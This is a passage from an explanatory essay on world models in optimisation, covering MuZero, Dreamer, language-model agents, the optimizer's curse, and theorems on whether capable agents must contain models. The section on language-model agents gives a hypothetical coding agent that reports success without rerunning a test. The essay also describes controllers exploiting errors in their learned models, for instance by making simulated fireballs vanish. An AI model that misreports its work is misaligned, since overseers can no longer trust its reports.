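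Demski suspects that things become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program, but he doesn't say where. The point would be hard to locate because the series doesn't follow a single scale. From the thermostat to the plant, the mechanism gets more complicated but no model appears. The missile may have a model, but a plant such as an oak copes with a far wider range of problems.

### MuZero and Dreamer

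AlphaZero plans with rules that its programmers gave it. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, has to learn a substitute for them. It consists of three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(what it has observed so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero uses three functions. The function h turns the board or screen into an internal state, which is a collection of numbers. The function g takes a state and an imagined move, and predicts the reward and the next state. The function f takes any state, rates the possible next moves, and estimates how well the game will go from there. By applying g several times, MuZero can follow a line of play without making any moves in the actual game.

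To choose a real move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search on these functions. Each simulation works forwards from the current state, favouring moves that look good or that earlier simulations rarely tried. When it reaches a new state, it uses the estimate v to update the scores of the moves that led there. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks a move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that began with it, so a move that began 600 of 800 simulations has a 75% chance of being played.

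Training adjusts MuZero so that its predicted rewards match the real ones, its value estimate v matches how the game went, and its move probabilities p match the moves that the search favoured. Nothing requires the internal state to resemble a chessboard, or to contain enough information to reconstruct one. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and beat the best earlier model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

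Extra simulations helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, and its Atari performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. With a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy p without search, it still did well at Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. MuZero's design is plainly model-based, but we can't infer from that alone how much of a given performance comes from planning during play.

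The Dreamer programs use a learned model mainly before they act. Their forerunner, PlaNet, used model predictive control, so it planned while acting. Dreamer replaced this with what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls "background planning". *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which has three networks. A world model learns from recorded experience to predict the results of actions. An "actor" tries out actions in imagined sequences of 16 steps, and a "critic" estimates the rewards after the last step. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. When Dreamer plays the real game, the actor picks each action immediately, "without lookahead".

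At that point, Dreamer's actor still takes the world model's summary of the present situation as its input. Like the robot vacuum cleaner with its floor plan, Dreamer uses its model to keep track of where things stand but not to compare futures.

The third version still gathers experience in the real game while it trains. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), trained without any contact with the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play of *Minecraft*, first by predicting the video and imitating the players, and then by practising inside its own model. Its task was to obtain diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe, one of the later steps, in 29% and obtained diamonds in only 0.7%, but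 practice in the model consistently beat imitation alone. All of that practice took place in a model with known faults. The model's memory reaches back only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Markets and the firms inside them

Markets and firms combine a process that acts directly on the world with many that work through models. A market tests products and companies by whether real customers pay for them. It makes no forecasts, though its participants do. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* calls the market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because somebody else has to come up with the offers it weighs. Uber, for example, uses past demand to forecast where passengers will want cars and moves drivers there in advance. Data centres run optimisation programs to decide which machine should do which job. The essay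 borrows an image from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them, and most of the view is green.

The essay treats bankruptcy as the counterpart of death in evolution, a slow test on real results that keeps the faster planning inside firms in check. But it also notes that, although companies vary and markets eliminate some of them, a successful company can't copy itself as a bacterium can. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Selection among firms is therefore nearer to Demski's simple filter than to natural selection, since each round of survivors passes on so little to the next. Good practices do spread between companies, but mostly because people notice and imitate them, which relies on those people's models of what works.

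### Language-model agents

The language-model agents of 2026 are the hardest artificial systems to classify from their design. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow, which determines the next step. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run a program. A tool carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads before it writes again.

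Much of this is trial and error in the world. An agent repairing software can edit the code, run the tests, read the failures and edit again, much as the person with the balance learns about each rock by weighing it. The agent usually stores what it learns in its memory or working text, without changing the network's weights.

The same agent may also write a plan before it starts. This is a search if the agent drafts several plans, predicts how each would turn out and chooses between them, but not if it writes only one, because it then has no alternatives to compare. Some systems do search this way. Upreti and colleagues mention SimuRA, which simulates candidate actions before it acts, using a world model built from a language model. Zhu lists others, including WebDreamer, that use a separate simulator to predict the results of actions.

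There is also the question of whether the language model itself contains a world model. Zhu shows why ordinary training might produce one. If the training text alternates between observations and actions, learning to predict the next piece of text means learning two things at once:

the policy: p(next action | history, goal)

the forecast: p(next observation | history, action, goal)

One network can do both without separate modules. But Zhu warns that this kind of training doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches. Upreti and colleagues describe the result in current agents as implicit and fragmented. These agents' knowledge of how the environment responds comes mainly from what their tools return, and they largely lack a model of cause and effect.

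A hypothetical coding agent illustrates the problem. It changes a "<" to "<=" to fix a failing test and gets a different test result. It then edits the file again, accidentally restores the original "<", and reports success without rerunning the test. Its record of its own actions is wrong, and it has stopped checking against the world when a check would have exposed the mistake.

Upreti and colleagues propose classifying agents by their behaviour. They call the behaviour model-free if an agent repeats a failed call, and model-based if it recognises the type of error and changes strategy. The model-based label seems too generous, because training could easily have taught the agent a rule such as "after a permission error, try another folder", which it could follow without predicting anything. The rat experiments guard against a similar mistake by changing the outcome without letting the rats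 experience the change. In a comparable test, researchers would tell an agent that a tool it has used many times now overwrites files, then see whether it changes its plan before the next call. Determining whether the network searches internally would still require evidence from inside it.

### The cases side by side

The table classifies each process by how it is designed to work while running. "Learned" means that an individual or a program learned the model, rather than people supplying it or evolution building it in.

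| Process | Where the evaluation happens | Learned model? | Searched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water running downhill | Nowhere: it has no candidates | No | No |
| Bacterium following food | In the world, one run at a time | No | No |
| Plant | In the world, by feedback | No | No |
| Thermostat | In the world, by feedback | No | No |
| Natural selection | In the world, on whole organisms | No | No model to search, but it selects |
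| Rat acting from habit | In the world, during earlier training | Not in use | No |
| Rat sensitive to devaluation | On a forecast of the outcome | Yes | Perhaps, one step ahead |
| Person planning a journey | In the head or on a map | Yes, often with borrowed ones | Yes |
| Guided missile with a fixed formula | In the world, by feedback | Usually not: engineers supply any model | No |
| Guided missile with model predictive control | On the model | Usually not: engineers supply it | Yes |
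| Route planner | On the map | Mostly not: people supply the map | Yes |
| Chess engine | On an internal board | No: programmers supply the rules | Yes |
| MuZero | On its learned functions | Yes | Yes, at each search |
| Dreamer in training | Mainly in imagined sequences | Yes | Yes, in the background |
| Dreamer in play | Nowhere: the actor picks at once | Yes, for tracking the present | No |
| Market | In the world, by sales and bankruptcies | None of its own | No |
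| Planning department of a firm | On forecasts | Often | Yes |
| Language-model agent with tools | In the world, by running the tools | Partly, and unreliably | Not by design |
| Language-model agent with a simulator | On the simulator, then in the world | Yes | Yes |

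## What does a model gain an optimiser, and what does it cost?

Natural selection produced eyes and wings without a model. Building a model is therefore worthwhile only if it helps the optimiser enough to make up for the time and effort it takes.

### What a model makes possible

A model lets an optimiser gather useful information before anyone knows what the task will be. In Wentworth's example, you can weigh the rocks and fill in the spreadsheet before you see the reference weight. Suppose there are 1,000 rocks and you have only the balance. Every new reference weight then takes at least 1,000 weighings, because you have to try each rock against it. With spare time beforehand, you can instead use about 10,000 weighings to put the rocks in order and write the order down. After that, you compare a new reference weight with the middle rock, rule out half the list and repeat, which takes about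 ten weighings. By the eleventh reference weight, you have done fewer weighings in total than you would have without the list.

You could get the same benefit without a list by lining up the rocks themselves on a shelf, but most things are harder to rearrange. To sort a city's streets by length, for example, you need a table of them.

The same model can also serve many tasks, which is why Wentworth calls a map a capital investment. The taxi driver's stored estimate of 8 points for turning left is much less flexible. If she starts to care about scenery instead of speed, the estimate becomes useless, but she can still use her knowledge of where the turn leads.

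Trials on a model usually take fewer resources than trials in the world. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. PILCO, a program that learns a model of the cart and plans on it, can solve the problem in as few as 10 attempts, while standard model-free methods can struggle to solve it in 10,000. Part of the difference comes from knowing which decisions mattered. If a program plays 100 games of the video game *Pong*, makes 200 decisions in each and wins 12, a simple model-free method marks all 2,400 decisions in the winning games as good, including the blunders, and relies on thousands more games to average out the mistakes. With a model, a program can trace how a particular action led to a particular result.

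A model also lets an optimiser reject a fatal or irreversible mistake without making it. An engineer can watch a simulated bridge collapse and change the design. Hafner and colleagues give a similar reason for training Dreamer 4 on recordings alone, since letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often unsafe. A model protects only against mistakes it can predict.

### What it costs

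Someone has to survey the streets before anyone can plan with a street map, so for a single journey it might be quicker to measure a few routes directly. Models also require computing. PILCO needs so much of it that it cannot handle problems much harder than the cart and pole. Dreamer 4 handles far harder problems, but training its networks took between 256 and 1,024 specialised chips.

Models also leave things out, so whoever builds one has to guess what will matter later. If the next task is to find the most beautiful rock, a spreadsheet of masses won't help, but someone who still has the pile can look through it.

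Using the scale can also go wrong in more ways than using the balance. The scale may drift during the weighing, its readings may be too coarse, or you may pick up the wrong rock at the end. With the balance, only the instrument itself has to be reliable. Similarly, many feedback controllers work well even when the engineers' description of the machine is slightly wrong.

Search makes these errors more harmful because it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and a plan can score high either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

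### A hundred plans

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose you have 100 plans. Their true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Your model predicts the value of each plan, with an error:

predicted value = true value + error

The errors are independent of the true values and average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so your model has no general bias towards optimism.

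The predictions vary more than the true values because they also include the model's errors. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan has a predicted value of about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

Only part of that is real. For normal distributions, the expected share is

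real share = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or half. A high prediction owes as much to luck as to merit, and the plan delivers about 1.8.

You could instead try plans directly in the world. If each trial reveals a plan's true value, the best of 16 trials also averages about 1.8. Searching 100 plans on the model is therefore roughly as effective, on average, as trying 16 in the world.

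Now suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) = 3.16, so the best-looking plan has a predicted value of 2.51 × 3.16 = 7.9. Only a tenth of that is real, so the plan delivers about 0.8, slightly less than the average of 0.85 for the best of three real trials.

| Standard deviation of the model's errors | Predicted value of the best-looking plan | What it delivers | Real trials needed to match it |
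|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | about 16 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | slightly fewer than 3 |

The less accurate the model, the higher the value it predicts for its top-ranked plan. Searching through more plans doesn't improve the real result much. With 1,000 plans and the worst of the three models, the top-ranked plan has a predicted value of about 10.2 but an actual value of 1.0, which is what you would expect from the best of four real trials.

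Despite these drawbacks, a model can still be worth using because real trials can be dangerous. If each one carried a 5% chance of ruin, you would have only a 44% chance of surviving 16 of them.

The gap between prediction and result is an example of the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler (2006) described for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than predicted, on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth exactly zero, so any difference between the estimates is error. On average, the highest of three estimates is then too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of thirty by about two.

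The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chance rises to 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

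Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what you believed about such options before the analysis. In the 100-plan example, you would halve every prediction if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, or divide it by ten if the standard deviation is 3. You will then expect the right amount from the plan you choose, but you will still choose the same plan, because dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order.

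The remedy changes the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A plan with a predicted value of 3 and an error of 1 has an expected value of 1.5, while one with a predicted value of 4 and an error of 3 has an expected value of 0.4. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior is supposed to come from, which seems to me the remedy's main weakness in practice.

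The calculation requires the spread of the true values and the size of the model's errors. People know least about those errors in situations where nobody has tested the model.

The comparison above assumed that a trial reveals a plan's true value, but the same curse can affect real trials. A company that tests 100 changes to its website, each on a limited number of visitors, will also tend to pick a winner whose result was partly luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies much the same remedy to such experiments, pulling each estimate towards what is typical. If trials are as noisy as the model, they are no more accurate than it is.

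### The agent that stopped the fireballs

In the 100-plan example, the errors are equally large for every plan. But a learned model tends to make its worst errors in situations unlike its training data, and a search can lead straight to those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered this problem with a scenario from the video game *Doom* in *World Models*, an earlier paper with the same title as the survey by Zidan and colleagues.

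The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary method that kept the versions that survived longest, and then put the controller into the real game.

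In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage in finding them because it received the predicting network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

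They made the model harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. A setting called the temperature controls how much:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model, and beat the top score of 820 on a public leaderboard.

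Exploitation only partly explains the first row. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters failed to shoot whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. This was an omission in the model, whereas the vanishing fireballs were errors that the search found. In both cases, the score in the model didn't reveal the problem. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game 100 times at each temperature.

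### Recent work on training inside models

Training inside learned models has become common in robotics, where real-world practice is slow and breaks things. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that this kind of training fails when the system being trained exploits the model.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, train policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Their world model predicts video, and it may show the gripper picking up an object that the real gripper would have missed. If training rewards that imagined success, the policy learns movements that miss the object. The paper gives two reasons why the model's errors grow. The model predicts each new stretch of video from its own earlier predictions, so small mistakes build up. The policy also changes as it learns and starts to make movements that the model's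 training data didn't cover. In their training runs, success in the model could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind.

One of their remedies is to start some imagined runs close to the difficult moment, such as the grasp, so that errors have fewer frames to build up. Another is to pause partway through, run the improved policy in the test environment, and retrain the model on what happened. It matters which policy produces the new data. On two sets of tasks, a model trained on 1,500 runs of the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more runs of the original policy raised this to only 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

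Across four sets of tasks, the full method raised success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training the policy directly on the same number of runs, without a model, raised it to 44.6%. The test environment was itself a simulator, so in those tests the video model was imitating another model. On physical robots, success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% for one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% for another with less precise control, over 30 trials per task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical bound on how far a policy trained this way might fall short in reality.

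Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the model alone and discount its less believable predictions. A second network gives each imagined clip a score H between 0 and 1 for how unreliable it looks, and the policy's reward becomes

adjusted reward = (1 − α × H) × original reward

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a success worth 1 in a clip with an H of 0.5 counts as 0.85. The best α depended on the task, because too strong a penalty also throws away useful practice. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the policy it started from, which had learned only from demonstrations. That is encouraging, but 40 trials are too few to settle much. The second network is also a learned model, so a determined search might find its errors as well.

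In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues instead penalise the policy for straying too far from the behaviour in its recordings. When they adapt the system to particular tasks, they also keep training its predictions on a sample of play that doesn't favour successful runs, so that it doesn't overestimate the chance of success. They show why accuracy matters with Oasis, an older *Minecraft* model. When a person placed a few blocks in it, the model soon filled in large structures that nobody had built. An agent trained there could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a house.

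One reason to have a model is to find unfamiliar plans, and keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour makes this harder. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends checking whether a model's data support a prediction before learning from it, but adds that passing this check doesn't show that the policy has improved in reality, so the policy still has to be tested there.

### Going back and forth between model and world

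David Manheim replied to Wentworth that most optimisation goes back and forth between a model and the world. He thought Wentworth had overlooked the time and money each trial takes. If trying a key takes two seconds, there is no point in modelling the lock. An aircraft designer, by contrast, may simulate thousands of wings, test a few in a wind tunnel and fly one.

Suppose you can test only ten of the 100 plans in the real world. If you choose the ten at random, the best of them will be worth about 1.5 on average. If you instead test the ten that look best on the model with errors of 1, the best will be worth about 2.4, almost as much as if you had tested all 100. The model with errors of 3 is too unreliable to act on directly, since the plan it ranks highest is worth only 0.8, but using it to choose which ten to test still raises the result from 1.5 to about 2.0.

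Information can also flow the other way, as when Jiang and colleagues retrain their model on new runs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a similar system, World-VLA-Loop, and justifies it by noting that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy gets into.

Bankruptcy keeps the planning inside firms in check, an example of a wider pattern that the essayist Gwern describes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. A fast inner process learns or plans but may pursue the wrong thing, as when a company tries to increase its number of daily users and those users never bring in any money. A slow outer process, which does no planning, keeps or discards inner processes according to their real results.

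Gwern's example from AI is a DeepMind program that learned to play capture the flag in teams. The goal is to win, but one win or loss gives very little information about thousands of separate decisions. The 30 agents therefore learned from more frequent internal rewards for events within the game. An agent could collect plenty of these and still lose, so after each set of matches the program replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, with their internal rewards altered too. The inner process was reinforcement learning rather than planning on a model, but the outer process of replacing agents would correct a misguided planner in the same way.

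This kind of correction requires many competitors, successful ones that can copy themselves, and a final test that is hard to cheat. These conditions often fail. Gwern calls the outer test "uncheatable", but writes in the same essay that large companies can get by on monopoly or influence over regulators, and that firms such as Sears take decades to fail. The correction also comes late, because bankruptcy removes a company whose forecasts were wrong only after it has acted on them.

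## Must a generally capable agent contain a model?

Models take effort to build, and their errors can mislead a search, so an agent that did just as well without one would be better off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such agents are possible. In his view, the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know where the table is can look at it instead of storing a description that may be out of date. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of perceiving and acting.

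Virgo and colleagues note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks without any apparent model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write that the success of model-free programs on a wide range of tasks has largely supported Brooks's view. They then prove a theorem that seems to contradict him. Under their assumptions, any agent that is good enough at enough goals must contain a model of its environment, whether or not its designers put one there.

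People have tried since 1970 to prove that a generally capable agent must contain a model, or something close to it. The early attempts show that such a theorem can easily prove less than its name suggests.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A regulator here is anything that responds to a system's state to keep some outcome steady.

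For example, suppose the weather pushes a greenhouse 2 degrees above its usual temperature, 2 degrees below it, or leaves it alone, each a third of the time. The regulator sees the weather and can heat by 2 degrees, cool by 2 degrees or do nothing. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is a measure of its spread:

entropy = − Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible temperature. Without a regulator, there are three equally likely temperatures and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A regulator that cools when the weather warms and heats when it chills always produces the same temperature, so the entropy is zero. It has exactly one response for each kind of weather, and in that sense its responses mirror the system.

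Now suppose the greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in any weather as long as nobody touches the controls. The best and simplest regulator does nothing. It satisfies the theorem because it assigns a response to each state of the system, but the response is always the same, so it carries no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection, and say the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy contains no randomness. If two buttons have the same effect, a regulator that tosses a coin between them is needlessly complicated, and the theorem rules it out.

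Even the active regulator in the first greenhouse has only a policy, "heat when it is cold", and doesn't predict what heating would do. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), says that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial, while *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that it is worth knowing and that people still debate what the paper shows. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that are partly random, but doesn't cover the insulated greenhouse.

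Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding an information bottleneck. In his version, the regulator receives its information early, can carry forward only a summary, and finds out later which of many tasks it faces. Suppose you watch ten tosses of a bent coin and write yourself a note, and later somebody offers you a bet. If you know the bet will be at even odds, you only need to write down "heads" or "tails". If the odds could be anything, you need to write down how likely heads is, because for any two different probabilities there are odds at which you should take the bet in one case and refuse it in the other. You can leave out the order of the tosses, because no bet depends on it. With enough variety in the later tasks, the shortest summary that still allows the best possible choices is a set of probabilities about the system.

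That is much closer to what people mean by a model. The pressure to have one comes from not knowing the task in advance, as with the spreadsheet of rocks. However, Wentworth's theorem covers only regulators that perform optimally and store only the information they need, and few real systems do either.

Control engineers have an older result of this kind, the internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976). Roughly, to cancel a certain type of disturbance completely, and to keep doing so when the machine differs slightly from its specification, a controller must contain something that behaves like the disturbance. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes the principle as formalising, for linear control, the idea that regulation requires a model.

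Cruise control in a car shows why. Suppose a long hill calls for 10 extra units of throttle. A simple controller adds 2 units for every km/h that the car has lost, so the car settles 5 km/h too slow. It can't recover the full speed, because the controller would then add no extra throttle. Engineers therefore add a running total of past errors. The total grows while the car is too slow and stops growing once the error is gone, by which time it supplies the 10 units. It then stays constant, as the pull of the hill does. A ship's autopilot would need an internal oscillation with the same period as the waves to cancel a regular swell.

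Like the sunflower's clock, the running total tracks something outside the controller but doesn't predict the effects of different actions, and nothing searches over it. The principle is a solid result about a narrow kind of machine, but we can infer little from it about an agent that can pursue many different goals.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what must be true of an agent that can pursue many goals reasonably well. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They call the full list of these probabilities a world model. The agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other.

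A goal is a sequence of steps, each to be achieved now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault, and has to judge which is more likely to work. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent:

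agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

So if the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The limit applies to every goal up to depth n. The only assumption about how the agent works or was trained is that its policy is deterministic, meaning it always responds the same way to the same goal and history.

The proof uses a series of either-or goals to extract the probabilities from the agent. Suppose a robot is in a building where one door sticks. Each push opens the door with probability 0.7, which we don't know and want to infer from the robot's behaviour. We give the robot the goal of *either* pressing the red button and then having the door open at most six times in ten pushes, *or* pressing the blue button and then having it open more than six times in ten. The robot can't affect how often the door opens,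 so the best it can do is press the button that goes with the likelier result and then start pushing.

We then repeat the question with different limits in place of six:

| Limit | Chance of at most that many openings | Chance of more | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at a limit of seven. Seven openings in ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7, and we get it without touching the door or looking inside the robot. Each push takes two steps (get to the door and push it, then get the required result) and the button takes one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

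A robot that isn't perfect may switch at the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how wrong it can be. Pressing red at a limit of six would give it a 35% chance instead of 65%, a shortfall of 46%. That is more than δ = 0.1 allows, but a robot with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere between six and eight, so we could only conclude that the probability is roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

If we ask such questions about every state, action and result, we recover the whole model. This is the reverse of planning, because we work out the model from the policy and the goals instead of working out a policy from a model and a goal.

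### How accurate the model has to be

The theorem puts a limit on the error of each recovered probability. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, if a transition happens half the time and an agent never fails at goals of depth 51, which allow 25 tries, the limit on the error is √[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50] = √0.01 = 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is conservative, since a perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13 successes out of 25, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

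Halving the limit requires goals about four times as deep. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, but if it can maintain that rate up to depth 5,001, it still has to encode this probability to within about 0.03.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent knows about the unlikely accidents in its environment. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the limit on the error at depth 51 with no failures is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still make the best choice every time in our questions, because the event most likely won't occur in 25 tries.

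Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained ten agents at each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and used a simplified version of the questions. With questions up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Deeper questions helped only a little, and at depth 600 the most experienced agents had an average error of 0.031.

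Every one of these agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked anyway, which suggests that good performance on average may be enough in practice. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to plan with an internal model, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model that is already there. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a model would end up with one.

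### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem shows when an agent begins to need a model. If an agent's goals all concern the very next state, we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its performance, even if it performs perfectly.

The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect. Suppose the robot has three ways to push the door, each with the same unknown probability of opening it. A robot that always uses the first way is optimal for the goal "open the door with your next push", whether the door opens nearly always or hardly ever. If the pushes differed, an optimal robot's choice would reveal which one works best, but not how often it works.

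This fits the thermostat and the rat acting from habit. It also means part of Brooks's claim still holds, because a robot that only has to avoid the next obstacle can manage with a ranking of its actions. It needs probabilities when it has to compare long courses of action.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related result in 2024, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment, rather than changes of goal, must have learned a *causal* model. This takes more knowledge than pursuing different goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose an agent has noticed that a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer rise and fall together. That may be all it needs to plan in this room, whatever its goal. But if somebody puts an ice cube on the thermometer, the agent will go wrong unless it knows that the room's temperature causes the reading and not the reverse.

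### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never randomises and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomising creates an obvious loophole. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons presses the better one half the time, so it always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below a half. The limit on the error, with N for the number of tries, becomes

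|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P)L ÷ N ] + 2L ÷ 3N + 1 ÷ N, where L = ln[ 2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, with 25 tries and no failures, this comes to about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for an agent that doesn't randomise. As δ approaches a half, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds for an agent that sees only part of its environment, or even none of it. This implies that even a blind agent must know its surroundings, but he explains why the result is weaker than it sounds. The goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the agent can wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough, perhaps without realising that it has achieved the goal. Its first choice shows all its knowledge, which it needs only because the goals refer to the true state of the door. If the goals referred to what the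 agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be perfect without knowing anything about that world. The result might also be false if the agent were penalised for slowness.

His third change, for agents that don't randomise, simplifies the questions. "At most six times in ten" covers hundreds of different sequences of results, and an agent might be good at ordinary tasks but bad at goals like this. Cifuentes asks the agent to choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. Suppose an agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row. If its bets are right, the probability of success p satisfies

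(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³

which puts it between about 0.28 and 0.32. Two simple questions have already located it quite well. With questions of this kind, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n) ÷ n, faster than in the original formula, and the number of questions grows only in line with n.

### Agents that are good on average

A limit on failure for every single goal is a lot to ask. Nayebi requires only that the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall as a fraction of the best possible success rate, be low on *average* over the either-or questions. The agent may randomise, but at this stage it still sees the true state. If the average regret is r and each question allows N tries, the average error over all transitions is at most

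t ÷ √N + r ÷ c, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ N

where c = 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ) and t = √[ (1 + 2γ) ÷ (1 − 2γ) ]. The number γ, between 0 and a half, is how far a bet has to be from a coin toss before the proof relies on the agent to get it right. You can choose whichever γ gives the best figure. With an average regret of 0.1, 2,500 tries and γ = 0.35, t is about 2.4 and c about 0.82, so the limit is about 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17.

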